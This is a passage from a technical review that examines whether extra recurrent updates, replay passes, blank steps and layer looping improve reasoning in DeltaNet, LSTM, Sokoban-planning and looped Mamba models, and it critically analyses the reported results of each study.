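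The survey's view is more plausible for learning from examples. A matrix fitted to many key-value pairs also gives outputs for new keys. If every value is its key rotated by the same angle, a few pairs determine the rotation, and the fitted matrix applies it to new keys. MesaNet does fairly well on tasks of this general kind. After 100 examples, it unscrambled 10.1% of words correctly, compared with 8.9% for gated DeltaNet and 7.0% for the transformer. More optimisation can therefore uncover a rule that isn't explicit in any single pair. But within one layer, the rule must be a linear map from keys to values, and further steps add nothing once the layer has the best one.

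### More steps per token in DeltaNet's relatives

Song and Chen made the layer write repeatedly without changing the update rule. In most DeltaNet-style models, a short filter mixes each token's key and value with those of the three tokens before it, using weights that depend only on position. Song and Chen replaced this filter with attention over the same four tokens. An important token can then dominate several windows in a row, so the layer writes similar key-value pairs at successive steps, which approximates several steps of gradient descent on one pair.

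They tested this in two models related to gated DeltaNet, each with about 340 million parameters. On retrieval tests, where the model has to find a fact hidden in a long text, the average score rose from 38.8% to 43.6% in KDA (Kimi Delta Attention) and from 35.0% to 40.3% in Gated DeltaNet-2, which has separate gates for erasing and writing. The average on eight tests of language understanding and common sense rose by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively.

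Song and Chen also checked whether repeated descent was the cause. They measured how often the write immediately after a given pair reduced the error in recalling that pair. In the middle layer of the modified KDA, this happened 65.6% of the time, but only 37.8% of the time when they removed the original token's contribution to the later pairs. This is good evidence that repetition works as intended there. But in the middle and last of the three layers they measured in Gated DeltaNet-2, the modification made the next write less likely to reduce the earlier error, and retrieval still improved. Repeated descent therefore can't be the whole explanation, and in that model it may not explain the improvement at all.

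DeltaProduct is the clearest case in which several updates per token let a layer do something new, in this case track rearrangements of several objects. The paper presents the extra updates as extra steps of gradient descent. But when Siems and colleagues restricted $\beta$ to values between 0 and 1, their models failed to learn the tracking tasks even at the lengths used in training, however many updates they made. The models succeeded only when $\beta$ could be as high as 2. In a model that had learned to track four objects with two updates per token, $\beta$ in one attention-like unit was close to 2 for both updates on all 24 possible rearrangements.

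At $\beta = 2$, the factor $1 - \beta$ is $-1$, so the step overshoots the target and leaves an error of the same size on the other side. The step makes no progress as optimisation, but it is useful because it reflects the state. DeltaProduct's success is therefore evidence that a wider choice of matrices helps, and it gives little support to the idea that reasoning improves because a memory gets closer to its optimum.

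The survey reports mixed results for long runs of updates. After about a million update steps, a version of Titans with about 250 million parameters matched a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters at recalling a fact it had seen once. This tested only recall, and every update step had an input token. The survey also cites a failed attempt to reproduce Infini-attention, a transformer that compresses old text into a memory using a rule like DeltaNet's. The more often that model compressed its memory, the worse it performed on long texts.

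### Conclusions that no stored pair contains

Suppose a state has stored the links A → B and B → C perfectly. Both recall errors are zero, so both gradients are zero, and gradient descent doesn't change the state. It never adds the link A → C, because the objective has no term for that link.

To derive it, a model has to look up both links in turn and then write a new pair with A as its key and C as its value. The derivation consists of the lookups and the construction of the new pair, and the descent step only stores the result. A single DeltaNet layer cannot use what it reads to form its next key and value. Feedback steps would make this possible. Running the text through the layers again could also work, since the keys and values of the second reading can include results from the first.

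### Rereading a chunk before the cache is cleared

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, tried this second approach in hybrid models. Their models have a limited attention window and lose everything in the attention cache when the window is full, so afterwards only the states of the recurrent layers hold what the model has read. Before each loss, the model gets extra time to prepare those states:

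1. The program gives the model a chunk of $L$ tokens, which fills the window.
2. The model runs the chunk through its layers, and the recurrent layers update their states.
3. The model runs the same chunk through the same layers again, starting from the updated states and from the output vectors of the previous pass. It makes $N$ passes in total.
4. The program discards the output vectors and clears the attention cache. The recurrent states remain.
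5. After the last chunk, the model answers in a single ordinary pass.

With $N = 1$ this is an ordinary hybrid model. Lee and colleagues call the extra passes "sleep", after the replay of recent experience in sleeping animals, which neuroscientists think helps move memories into longer-term storage. During training, the learning signal flows back from the answer through every pass over every chunk. The recurrent layers keep their usual update rule, and training shapes the keys and values that each pass feeds into it.

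The passes during sleep are replay steps rather than blank steps, because two different texts would produce different inputs to the update as well as different states. Lee and colleagues note that the model receives no external tokens during sleep, which sounds much like the survey's self-iteration, but the chunk's vectors still go through the layers on every pass, and the attention layers compare its tokens with one another each time. The passes also contain a layer loop, since each pass after the first begins with the vectors that the previous pass produced.

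The program throws away the refined vectors, so extra passes can help with an evicted chunk only by changing the recurrent states. In other experiments with looped layers, the refined vectors themselves could also explain an improvement.

### Results on puzzles and word problems

Lee and colleagues started with Rule 110, a cellular automaton with no known shortcut for computing its later states. Their model had two attention layers and two gated DeltaNet layers. It read four unrelated rows of 24 cells, losing its attention cache after each, and then had to give the first cell of every row as it would be after $t$ steps of the rule. The input length stayed fixed as $t$ varied, so a drop in accuracy at larger $t$ would not mean that the rows had become harder to store. Without extra passes over the context, accuracy fell quickly as $t$ grew.

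At 32 steps, the model without extra passes reached about 10% after nearly five billion training tokens. With two passes it reached about 20%, and with three or four it reached more than 30%. If an answer counts only when all four cells are right, guessing would score about 6%. If errors on the four cells are also independent, accuracy on a single cell rose from roughly 56% to at least 74%. The extra passes helped, but the models were still far from simulating the rule reliably.

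The next task, Depo, uses a list of links such as b → a and f → l that together form one closed loop of up to 75 nodes. The model reads the links in shuffled order and then has to name the node that lies $k$ links after a given one. The list fills four attention windows, and the model loses each before reading the next. It also does not know the starting node or $k$ until it has lost the whole list. (The paper's text gives this model ten layers and a figure caption gives it four.)

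With one pass, the model made little progress on questions of four or more links. With two passes, it stalled at eight or more. Only the model with four passes improved on questions of 16 links, and that improvement had just begun when training ended. Longer chains needed more passes, as one would expect if extra passes add reasoning steps.

Depo also comes closer than the other tasks to testing reasoning from the hidden state. While the model rereads the fourth window, the links from the first three exist only in its recurrent states. If the links are spread evenly, only about one path in 64 has all four links in one window, so a model that answers four-link questions must combine links from different windows. It may do so while rereading or during the single pass in which it answers, but the results do not show which.

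For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used GSM-Infinite, which generates school-style word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations and many distracting sentences. The problems were 2,000 to 3,300 tokens long, and the window held 2,000. The question came first, so the model could select relevant information as it processed the rest, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

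They fine-tuned two existing models. Jet-Nemotron 2B is a hybrid with 28 blocks of layers, and the middle 14 took part in the extra passes. Ouro 1.4B already repeats its layers but has only attention, so they added six recurrent layers. In another experiment with Ouro, they cut the window to 512 tokens and let it slide along the text, so the model lost old tokens gradually.

| Model | Operations in the problem | One pass | With extra passes |
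|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron, up to 6 passes | 6 | 74.2% | 81.2% |
| Jet-Nemotron, up to 6 passes | 8 | 35.1% | 38.8% |
| Ouro, up to 4 passes | 6 | 41.9% | 61.5% |
| Ouro, up to 4 passes | 8 | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Ouro with a sliding window of 512 tokens | 2 | 59.6% | 90.5% |

In the 2,000-token setting, the models often scored close to the maximum on problems with two or four operations, whatever the number of passes, so the gains appear mainly on harder problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that extra passes help most on problems that need deeper reasoning. The figures only partly support this, because both models gained more points at six operations than at eight. Jet-Nemotron's gain at eight operations may also be partly chance. If the 1,600 test problems are spread evenly over one to eight operations, there are about 200 of each, and the gain amounts to about seven problems. Ouro's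 gain at six operations is too large to explain this way.

The largest gain in the table is on the easiest problems, which have two operations, when the window was short. These problems need little serial depth, but the model has to find a few relevant sentences in a text several times longer than its window. Lee and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that extra passes improve the compression and retrieval of the text. Replay can thus raise accuracy a great deal by improving memory alone, and better memory probably also explains some of the gain on six-operation problems.

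### Costs and missing comparisons

The model finishes the extra passes before it answers, so they do not delay the answer, but it has to stop at the end of each window to reread the chunk. With $N$ passes, the number of tokens processed per second in training falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so four passes make training about four times slower. Processing the windows one after another adds little time beyond that, as long as each window is large enough to keep the processor busy. The experiments were small. Each Rule 110 run took less than a day on one graphics processor, and the others took one or two days on a faster one. Lee and colleagues also warn that training through many passes can be unstable.

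The comparison between different values of $N$ is fair in several respects. The models have the same parameters and see the same training data in the same order, and in the puzzle experiments Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate that suited the one-pass model. But they matched the number of training tokens, not the amount of computation. A model with four passes does about four times as much arithmetic on the text as the one-pass model. Lee and colleagues state explicitly that by failure they mean failure within a fixed number of training tokens. A one-pass model with more layers, or with four times as much training, might close some of the gap.

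On each pass, the attention layers can also combine tokens anywhere in the chunk, and the vectors they produce become the input to the next pass. Nearly all the useful computation may happen in these vectors, in which case the recurrent layers would need to update their states only once, on the last pass. One could test this by letting the states change only on that pass and checking whether accuracy falls. Replaying the original token vectors on each pass, instead of the refined ones, would show how much rereading contributes without the layer loop. The reported results include neither comparison. The experiments compare models trained with different numbers of passes, so they also do not show whether a trained model would benefit from more passes than it had in training.

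The same setup could test the survey's claim directly. After clearing the cache, the program could feed the model a run of identical placeholders before it answers, and block attention to everything except those placeholders. In Depo, the list of links would then be available only in the recurrent states. If the model got better at four-link questions with more placeholders, the improvement could not come from rereading the list. The analysis of linear layers suggests that any gain would be limited.

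## Experiments that gave recurrent networks extra time

In theory, a nonlinear recurrent network can compute something new at every blank step. Researchers have given such networks extra updates since at least 2016, but in most of these experiments the network kept receiving its input during the extra updates, so those updates were replay steps rather than blank steps. The main exception is a small study that gave LSTM language models blank steps, which did not improve their average prediction.

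### Letting the network decide when to stop

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Alex Graves let a network determine how many updates to make before it takes in the next input. After each update, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and it moves on once these values add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, it stops after the third update. It then passes on an average of its three states with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where the last weight is reduced so that they add up to 1. Training penalises both errors and extra updates. Graves had to set the size of the penalty for extra updates by hand, and the results depended heavily on it.

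He tried the method on four artificial tasks. Three of them pack a sequential problem into single input vectors. In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. In the logic task, each vector lists up to ten logical operations for the network to apply in order. In the addition task, each vector holds a number of up to five digits, and the network keeps a running total. In the sorting task, the network instead receives between 2 and 15 numbers one at a time, then lists their positions in order of increasing value.

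| Task | Errors with one update per input | Errors with extra updates |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | almost 40% | under 5% |
| Logic | about 20% | almost none |
| Sorting | about 12% | about 6% |

Random guessing would give 50% errors on parity. On addition, the networks with extra updates were perfect at every time penalty Graves tried.

He acknowledges that he designed the first three tasks to favour the method. A single-layer network that makes one update per vector must solve the whole problem with one nonlinear operation. Sorting is a fairer test, and on that task the best networks needed about nine times as much computation to halve the error rate.

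The number of updates also grew with the size of the problem, as it would in a step-by-step procedure. On addition, the most efficient networks made about one update per digit, and the more successful parity networks made more updates when there were more bits to check. However, the network received the full input vector again at every update, so it could process one digit at a time and never had to hold the whole problem in its state.

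The sorting task includes some blank steps, because the input is all zeros after the last number, while the network outputs the sorted positions. With one update per input, the LSTM got about 88% of the lists entirely right, so it could produce up to 15 correct answers in a row from its hidden state alone. But it may have computed the order while reading the list and only output it afterwards. Most of the extra updates came near the end of the list, when Graves presumes the network makes most of its comparisons. His results do not separate extra updates on the last few numbers from those on the zeros.

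Graves also trained LSTMs to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. The error was about the same with and without the method, and the networks made few extra updates. These came mainly at spaces between words, with longer pauses at commas and full stops. The networks spent no additional time on random identification numbers, which cannot be predicted with any amount of computation.

### Repeating every input a fixed number of times

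Adaptive computation time gives a network more updates and also lets it decide where to use them. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether the second part matters. Their comparison model makes the same number of updates for every input. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy and recorded how much training each version needed to get there:

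| Updates per input | Parity: training steps | Addition: training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not solved | not solved |
| Adaptive, best setting | 53,000 (average of 1.8 updates) | 899,000 (average of 5.1 updates) |
| 2 | 22,000 | not solved |
| 3 | 49,000 | 997,000 |
| 5 | 27,000 | 514,000 |
| 8 | 26,000 | 576,000 |

A fixed number of repeats did about as well as the adaptive method, and often better. Small differences in this table mean little, since the adaptive method's training time on parity ranged from 53,000 to 356,000 steps depending on the time penalty. But on these tasks the benefit clearly came from having more updates, and letting the network choose how many had no obvious advantage.

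The parity result also weakens the case that the network carried out a long chain of reasoning. Two updates were enough for vectors of 64 numbers, so the network cannot have been checking the bits one by one. With 128 units, it could detect the relevant entries in the first update and compare their count with a series of thresholds in the second, and the output layer could then combine the results. If so, one additional nonlinear operation would explain the whole improvement.

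Fojo and colleagues do not determine why repetition helps. They suggest that the network may refine an estimate gradually, or that more nonlinear operations let it represent more complex functions with the same parameters. Receiving the input again could also have helped. Sending zeros in place of the input after the first update would separate this effect from that of the additional operations, but neither Graves nor Fojo and colleagues ran that comparison.

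### A placeholder after every word

In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained a single-layer LSTM language model with 450 units and added blank steps by inserting the same "thinking token" after every word. This comes close to the self-iteration that *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* describes, except that new words keep arriving between the blank steps.

They measured perplexity on the real words only, leaving out the model's predictions of the placeholders:

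| Validation text | No placeholder | One per word | Two per word | Three per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Economics textbook | 49.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics questions | 19.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

One placeholder per word improved none of the four results, and more placeholders made all of them worse. Herel and Mikolov suggest that additional placeholders make the model more likely to forget what came before them. They also argue that the placeholders are meant to help the model think, not to lower average perplexity, so they searched for the sentences on which the two models differed most.

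One of these was a division problem, "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263 ? 18". Its perplexity fell from 16.8 to 13.1 with placeholders, which looks like a sign of better arithmetic. The paper's appendix lists the probability that each model gave to every word:

| Word | Probability without placeholders | Probability with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| remainder | 5.9% | 39.1% |
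| 8922293 | 0.0009% | 0.0029% |
| 263 | 0.0034% | 0.0043% |
| 18 (the correct answer) | 2.02% | 1.92% |

Perplexity depends on the logarithms of these probabilities, and the first two rows account for about 95% of the net improvement. The words in those rows come before the question is complete, when there is nothing yet to calculate. The model with placeholders was better at guessing what kind of question was coming, but slightly worse at predicting the answer itself, where calculation could have helped.

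The other example with listed probabilities is "Increase in deficit raises the interest rate". Its reported perplexity fell from 20.5 to 18.5 with placeholders, which should mean a higher total probability, but the product of the listed probabilities is about 18% *lower*. A symbol missing from the list, such as an end-of-sentence marker, might explain the discrepancy. The largest gain was on the first word.

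Selected sentences like these are poor evidence that blank steps help. Two LSTMs that start training from different random weights will also perform differently on many sentences, and a search for the largest differences will find some that favour either one. Herel and Mikolov do not report how much their results vary between training runs.

The average results are not strong evidence against blank steps either, because average prediction is a poor test of extra computation, as it was for the silent steps of Huang and colleagues. Even on the mathematics questions, perplexity mostly measures how well the model guesses the question's wording and numbers. The training settings may also have put the placeholders at a disadvantage. The learning signal went back through 70 positions, which covers 70 words without placeholders. If every version used this setting, the signal covered only 35 words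 with one placeholder per word and about 17 with three, so the model had less chance to learn what to remember.

A more informative experiment would place the blank steps only between the question and the answer, and count correct answers.

### Thinking before the first move in Sokoban

Researchers have found better evidence that extra computation steps help in agents that play Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Extra computation at the start can prevent such a mistake.

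Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built an agent from convolutional LSTMs. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each square's update depends mainly on the squares around it, much as in a cellular automaton such as Rule 110. The main version runs three layers three times per move, so each move takes nine layer computations in sequence. At each run, the top layer's output also goes back to the bottom layer.

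The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in simulator or search procedure. After training, Guez and colleagues forced it to do nothing for up to ten moves at the start of each puzzle. They tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty puzzles, and performance improved by about 5%. A simpler LSTM without the board-shaped state did not improve.

Unlike in some of the transformer studies, the same trained networks played with and without the pause, so the improvement must have come from the extra steps and not from changed weights. The agent had not practised with forced pauses either, so it was using more steps than its training had prepared it for.

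The network still received input during the pause. Guez and colleagues fed it the encoded picture of the board at every update, so the agent combined this repeated input with feedback from its top layer.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own version, with 1.29 million parameters, and studied the effect more closely. Their network solved 76.6% of the medium puzzles at the end of training. Six forced pauses, or 54 more layer computations, raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 pauses slightly reduced the gain. (A later paper from the same group gives the same 4.7% for ten presentations of the first picture.)

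The pause helped more on puzzles with longer optimal solutions, as expected if the extra steps extend a chain of reasoning. On puzzles that the network solved only with the pause, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it had no pause. But the amount of thinking time a puzzle needed did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm, so if the network was searching, it was not doing so in the same way as A*.

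The agent also gave itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle and returning to the same square without touching a box, although every move carries a small penalty. Most of these circles began within the first five moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six forced pauses removed about 75% of the early circles. In another test, they replaced each circle with pauses of the same length. In at least 60% of puzzles, the agent then made the same moves that had followed the circle, for at least 30 steps. The circles therefore seem to have served mainly as thinking time.

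### Plans in the hidden state

If the pauses help because the agent is planning, its hidden state should contain a plan that gets better during the pause. Two groups looked for one by using linear probes to predict, from part of the network's state, the direction in which the agent will later push a box off each square. A linear probe is a very simple classifier, so it can do little of the planning itself.

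Taufeeque and colleagues predicted future box movements with an F1 score of 86.4%. F1 combines missed and false predictions into one score, and 100% is perfect. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. During the forced pauses, the decoded plans became longer and matched the agent's later moves more closely.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the same improvement over five pauses, which gave their agent 15 more runs through its layers. They also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million moves of training and tested how many more puzzles each copy solved with a pause. The benefit appeared reliably only once their probes could decode plans well.

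A decoded plan might still be a by-product that the agent doesn't use. To test this, Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for one of the boxes, then altered the agent's state to make it represent the long route. When they changed the third layer, the agent completed the puzzle by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for changes of similar size in random directions. The effect was smaller in the first layer, where the targeted changes worked 56.2% of the time and the random ones 31.5%.

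Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's plan for a box in harder, standard puzzles, which altered its action in 49.3% of cases. The agent often did not follow changes that would have led to an obvious dead end. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a dead end, the figure rose to 82.5%.

They also probed a network without recurrent state, which processes every picture from scratch. It represented future box movements almost as well as the recurrent network, with a probe F1 score of 84.5%, but its plans did not improve as the game went on. A decodable plan is therefore not evidence that a network repeatedly updates its plan, and the improvement during the pause is better evidence.

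Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this improvement to particular parts of the network. The state has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the agent should later leave that square in a certain direction. The network builds a route as follows:

1. The picture of the board activates a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
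2. Further updates extend these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps.
4. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

This explains why more updates can help. A route across the board takes many extensions to complete, and each builds on the one before. If the agent must move before the route is finished, it may push a box in a direction the finished route would have ruled out.

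To test whether the state carries this work forward, the researchers erased the old values in the 59 path channels and let the network recompute them from the picture of the board and the remaining channels. The success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. The success rate fell even though the board was visible throughout, so the network could not recover its plan just by looking again.

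### How much the repeated board may contribute

The erasure experiment shows that the hidden state is necessary for planning, but not that it is sufficient. Some signals that stop a route at a wall or a target come directly from the picture, and others come from channels that store fixed features of the board. Bush and colleagues also observed their agent planning in puzzles where walls appear and disappear, which it could not do if it planned only from its memory of the first picture.

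One could remove the picture after the first look and see whether the plan still improves. A failure would be hard to interpret in the existing agents, because they have never received an empty input in the middle of a puzzle, and the unfamiliar input alone might disrupt them. Including blank pauses in training would make the test fairer. Sokoban would be a good setting for the experiment because the state holds 32 channels for every square in each of three layers, which leaves room for a copy of the board.

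The studies disagree on whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues found cases where it seemed to form a simple plan, detect that it wouldn't work and switch to another. They describe its method as a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigns values to competing plans and found none, but they have low confidence in this result. The mechanism found in 2025 may partly reconcile these findings, because it can discard the end of a blocked route without scoring complete plans against each other.

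Longer thinking also doesn't help once the board is too large. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues modified the network to accept larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed at 16 or more, however many pauses it received. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues manually made the connections that extend a route 1.4 times as strong. This stabilised longer paths, and extra steps then allowed the network to solve a board 40 squares wide.

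### Several updates for every observation

More recent models build extra updates into ordinary operation. The Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes inspiration from the different timescales of activity in the brain. Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, describe it as looping over a static input. Their own model receives a stream of observations and makes several updates for each one. With $C_s$ as the encoded observation number $s$, each update is

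$$Z \leftarrow R(Z, C_s)$$

where $Z$ is the state and $R$ is a set of layers that stays the same throughout. After a fixed number of updates, the model moves to the next observation and carries $Z$ forward. Since $C_s$ enters every update, the extra ones are replay steps. The model makes none after the stream has ended.

Takashiro and colleagues tested a recurrent network on strings of brackets of 30 types, nested up to five deep. At each position, the network had to name the closing bracket that would match the most recent unclosed one. It updated its state five times per bracket. After training on strings of up to 40 brackets, it still got about 80% of positions right on strings of 100,000. LSTM and Mamba-2 models with one update per bracket became less accurate soon after strings exceeded the training length, and a version of Qwen3-4B trained on the same task had fallen to chance by about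 20,000 brackets.

This task does not need a chain of reasoning that grows with the string. At most five brackets are open at a time, so the number of possible situations is fixed, and an ordinary recurrent network could in principle track them with one update per bracket. Takashiro and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to what models *learn* from short examples, not to what they can represent. Training with the extra updates seems to have produced a rule that still worked on much longer strings.

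In a second test, the model received a series of small views from a walk through a maze and had to give the shortest route from start to goal. It trained on mazes 19 squares wide. The table gives its accuracy on mazes 39 squares wide, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

| Computation for each view | Accuracy on larger mazes |
|---|---|
| 1 update | 30.6% ± 13.5 |
| 2 updates | 43.1% ± 18.6 |
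| 4 updates | 59.5% ± 3.6 |
| 5 updates | 61.2% ± 1.9 |
| 8 updates | 67.3% ± 0.6 |
| 16 updates | 67.3% ± 3.2 |
| 5 different layers, once each | 50.9% ± 9.8 |
| 10 different layers, once each | 44.5% ± 16.4 |

Accuracy rose with the number of updates and levelled off at eight. The most useful comparison is between five updates with the same weights and five different layers, which require the same amount of arithmetic but have about twice as many parameters. The five layers improved on a single update by roughly two thirds as much as the five repeated updates did. That part of the improvement may come from depth alone, while the rest seems to come from applying one rule repeatedly. Results varied too much between runs for this split to be precise, but the result for ten different layers makes it unlikely that adding depth or parameters would close the gap.

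LSTM, Mamba-2 and DeltaProduct models solved mazes of the training size but mostly failed on larger ones. Takashiro and colleagues then put some of these components inside their own loop. An LSTM followed by a feedforward layer became competitive with their attention-based versions. Mamba-2 also did well in the loop, where its input was the sum of the current observation and the model's state $Z$. The matrix that multiplies Mamba-2's internal state therefore depends on what the model has already computed, as it does in a feedback step.

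## Experiments that loop the layers of state-space models

In Takashiro and colleagues' loop, Mamba-2 received a new input at every pass, computed partly from earlier passes. Other researchers have built whole language models and puzzle solvers on a similar principle. These systems run a block of state-space layers several times at each token, which deepens the computation without adding parameters.

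### One block, several passes

Suppose a model has a block of four Mamba layers and runs it three times per token. When a token arrives, the model works as follows:

1. The first pass takes the token's vector and sends it up through the four layers. Each layer updates its state and passes its output to the next layer.
2. The second pass takes the vector that the first pass produced and sends it through the same four layers, with the same weights.
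3. The third pass does the same with the output of the second, and the model predicts the next token from the result.

The passes share weights but not memory. Each layer has three states, one for each pass. In the lowest layer of the block, pass $r$ computes

$$S_t^{(r)} = A(h_t^{(r-1)})\, S_{t-1}^{(r)} + b(h_t^{(r-1)})$$

where $h_t^{(r-1)}$ is the output of the previous pass at the same token. The second pass therefore continues from the state that the second pass left at the previous token. Three passes update three states once each, and no state gets three updates in a row. Looped transformers have the same arrangement, with a separate key-value cache for every pass, as O'Neill and Reid (2026), in *Looped Latent Attention*, point out.

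This model computes exactly what a twelve-layer model would compute if layers 5 to 8 and layers 9 to 12 were copies of layers 1 to 4. Unlike blank steps, looping therefore adds serial depth, because it applies more layers in sequence, with nonlinear functions between passes. A 24-layer block that runs four times needs 96 sequential scans instead of 24.

A looped model with a fixed number of passes is still a linear recurrent model with a fixed number of layers, so the PNC1 limit applies to it. Looping can get a model past that limit only if the number of passes grows with the question.

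The model receives no new token between passes, but each state still changes only once per token. After the last token of a question, the model makes its three passes and answers, so no state keeps changing without new tokens.

### Arithmetic and repeated look-ups

In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) tested looped Mamba-2 models on arithmetic modulo 23, where the answer is the remainder after division by 23. The expressions put each operator before its two arguments, so "− × 3 5 + 2 4" means $(3 \times 5) - (2 + 4)$, which is 9. The model had to give the answer immediately, without writing any intermediate results. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

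| Separate layers | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 55.60% | 12.85% | 7.50% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.21% | 99.61% | 99.35% |
| 6 | 1 | 86.33% | 18.35% | 8.00% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.90% | 82.42% | 59.85% |
| 12 | 1 | 92.97% | 59.70% | 22.70% |
| 12 | 2 | 95.70% | 82.03% | 38.40% |
| 24 | 1 | 96.10% | 89.45% | 37.45% |

Each "layer" in this experiment is two consecutive Mamba-2 layers. With four layers, looping added 44 percentage points on expressions with 10 operations, 87 points on those with 16, and 92 points on those with 24. The number of parameters was held equal, and the improvement was largest on the problems that need the most serial depth. This is good evidence that extra serial steps help a state-space model reason.

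Depth alone does not explain the differences in the table, however. The 24-layer model has the same depth as the looped models and uses the same amount of computation. It could represent the best looped model exactly by storing the same four layers six times. A 24-layer model can therefore score higher than the 37.45% that this one reached after training. Sharing weights probably helped because the same few operations apply at every level of a nested expression, so a rule learned for one level can work for all of them.

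Yu and colleagues trained each model three times and reported the best run, because they wanted to measure expressive power rather than the reliability of training. The size of the gap between shared and separate layers is therefore uncertain, although a gap of 62 points is unlikely to disappear.

Their second task tests repeated look-ups in a sequence of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet. In the sequence "a d b a c b", the last letter is b. The previous b is in third place and is followed by a, so the answer after one hop is a. The second hop starts from this a, finds the earlier a in first place, and returns the letter after it, d. The models had to make 16 or 32 hops.

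A single layer run once was right 38.3% of the time on 16 hops and 41.1% on 32, compared with 25% for guessing. With six passes, the same layer reached 99.5% and 98.8%. Twelve separate layers scored 99.95% and 99.87%, so depth was enough here and sharing weights brought no further advantage. To follow 32 hops in six passes, the model must cover more than five hops per pass on average. A method that doubles the length of its jumps each round would need only five rounds, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the model learned such a method.

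### Looped language models

On ordinary text, the advantage of reusing layers mostly disappears. Yu and colleagues trained language models on 100 billion tokens and measured perplexity:

| Separate layers | Passes | Mamba-2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 21.96 | 21.48 |
| 6 | 4 | 19.98 | 19.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 18.66 | 18.53 |
| 12 | 2 | 18.21 | 18.06 |
| 24 | 1 | 16.15 | 16.40 |

Looping the layers always worked better than running them once, but 24 separate layers did much better with the same amount of computation. Even 12 separate layers run once beat 6 layers run four times, using half the computation.

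One likely reason is that predicting text depends heavily on stored knowledge, and looping a model's layers doesn't increase how much it can store. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Ouro, found that transformers store about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without a loop, but that the loop helped on tasks where the model had to combine facts.

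Ouro also uses a loop at a larger scale. The version with 1.4 billion parameters runs 24 attention layers four times and scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The two models had different training data, so the loop may account for only part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues started with eight passes but reduced them to four because training became unstable.

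The two columns of the table are almost the same, so looping helps the transformer about as much as it helps Mamba-2. This matters for the claim in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* because the benefit seems to come from the added loop and not from any special ability of a recurrent state to refine itself.

Yu and colleagues also report that looped models remain competitive on seven benchmarks of common sense and reasoning. These scores are weak evidence, because they average between 35% and 39%, and random guessing would give about 36%. When the researchers stopped a looped model with 140 million parameters after the first of its four passes, its perplexity rose from 14.68 to 46,375, but its benchmark average only fell from 37.79% to 37.68%.

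### Leaving the loop early

The same test shows that the number of passes could not be freely changed after training, because the extra depth was part of the function the model had learned. The perplexity was 12,907 after two passes and 465 after three, and became normal only after the fourth. Training had compared only the fourth pass's output with the correct next token, so the earlier outputs did not have to be usable.

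Yu and colleagues added the exit gate from Ouro to let easy tokens use fewer passes. After each pass, the gate computes a probability of stopping from the token's current vector. The model takes its prediction from the first pass at which the accumulated probability exceeds a threshold. In its original form, the gate saves no computation because the model still runs every pass and the gate only selects which output to use.

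Skipping later passes for some tokens to save time left gaps in the model's state. If a token exits after the first pass, the second pass's state is not updated for that token. If the next token does need a second pass, it continues from a state that is missing the skipped token. Yu and colleagues call this a *cache hole*. In a model with 370 million parameters, cache holes raised perplexity from about 12 to as much as 600.

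To fix this, the model was briefly trained further on texts in which half of the tokens skipped some of their later passes. It learned to predict from incomplete states, and its perplexity with skipping stayed within 3 to 4% of its perplexity with all passes. The most aggressive skipping made it 1.8 times as fast when it processed 64 texts at once.

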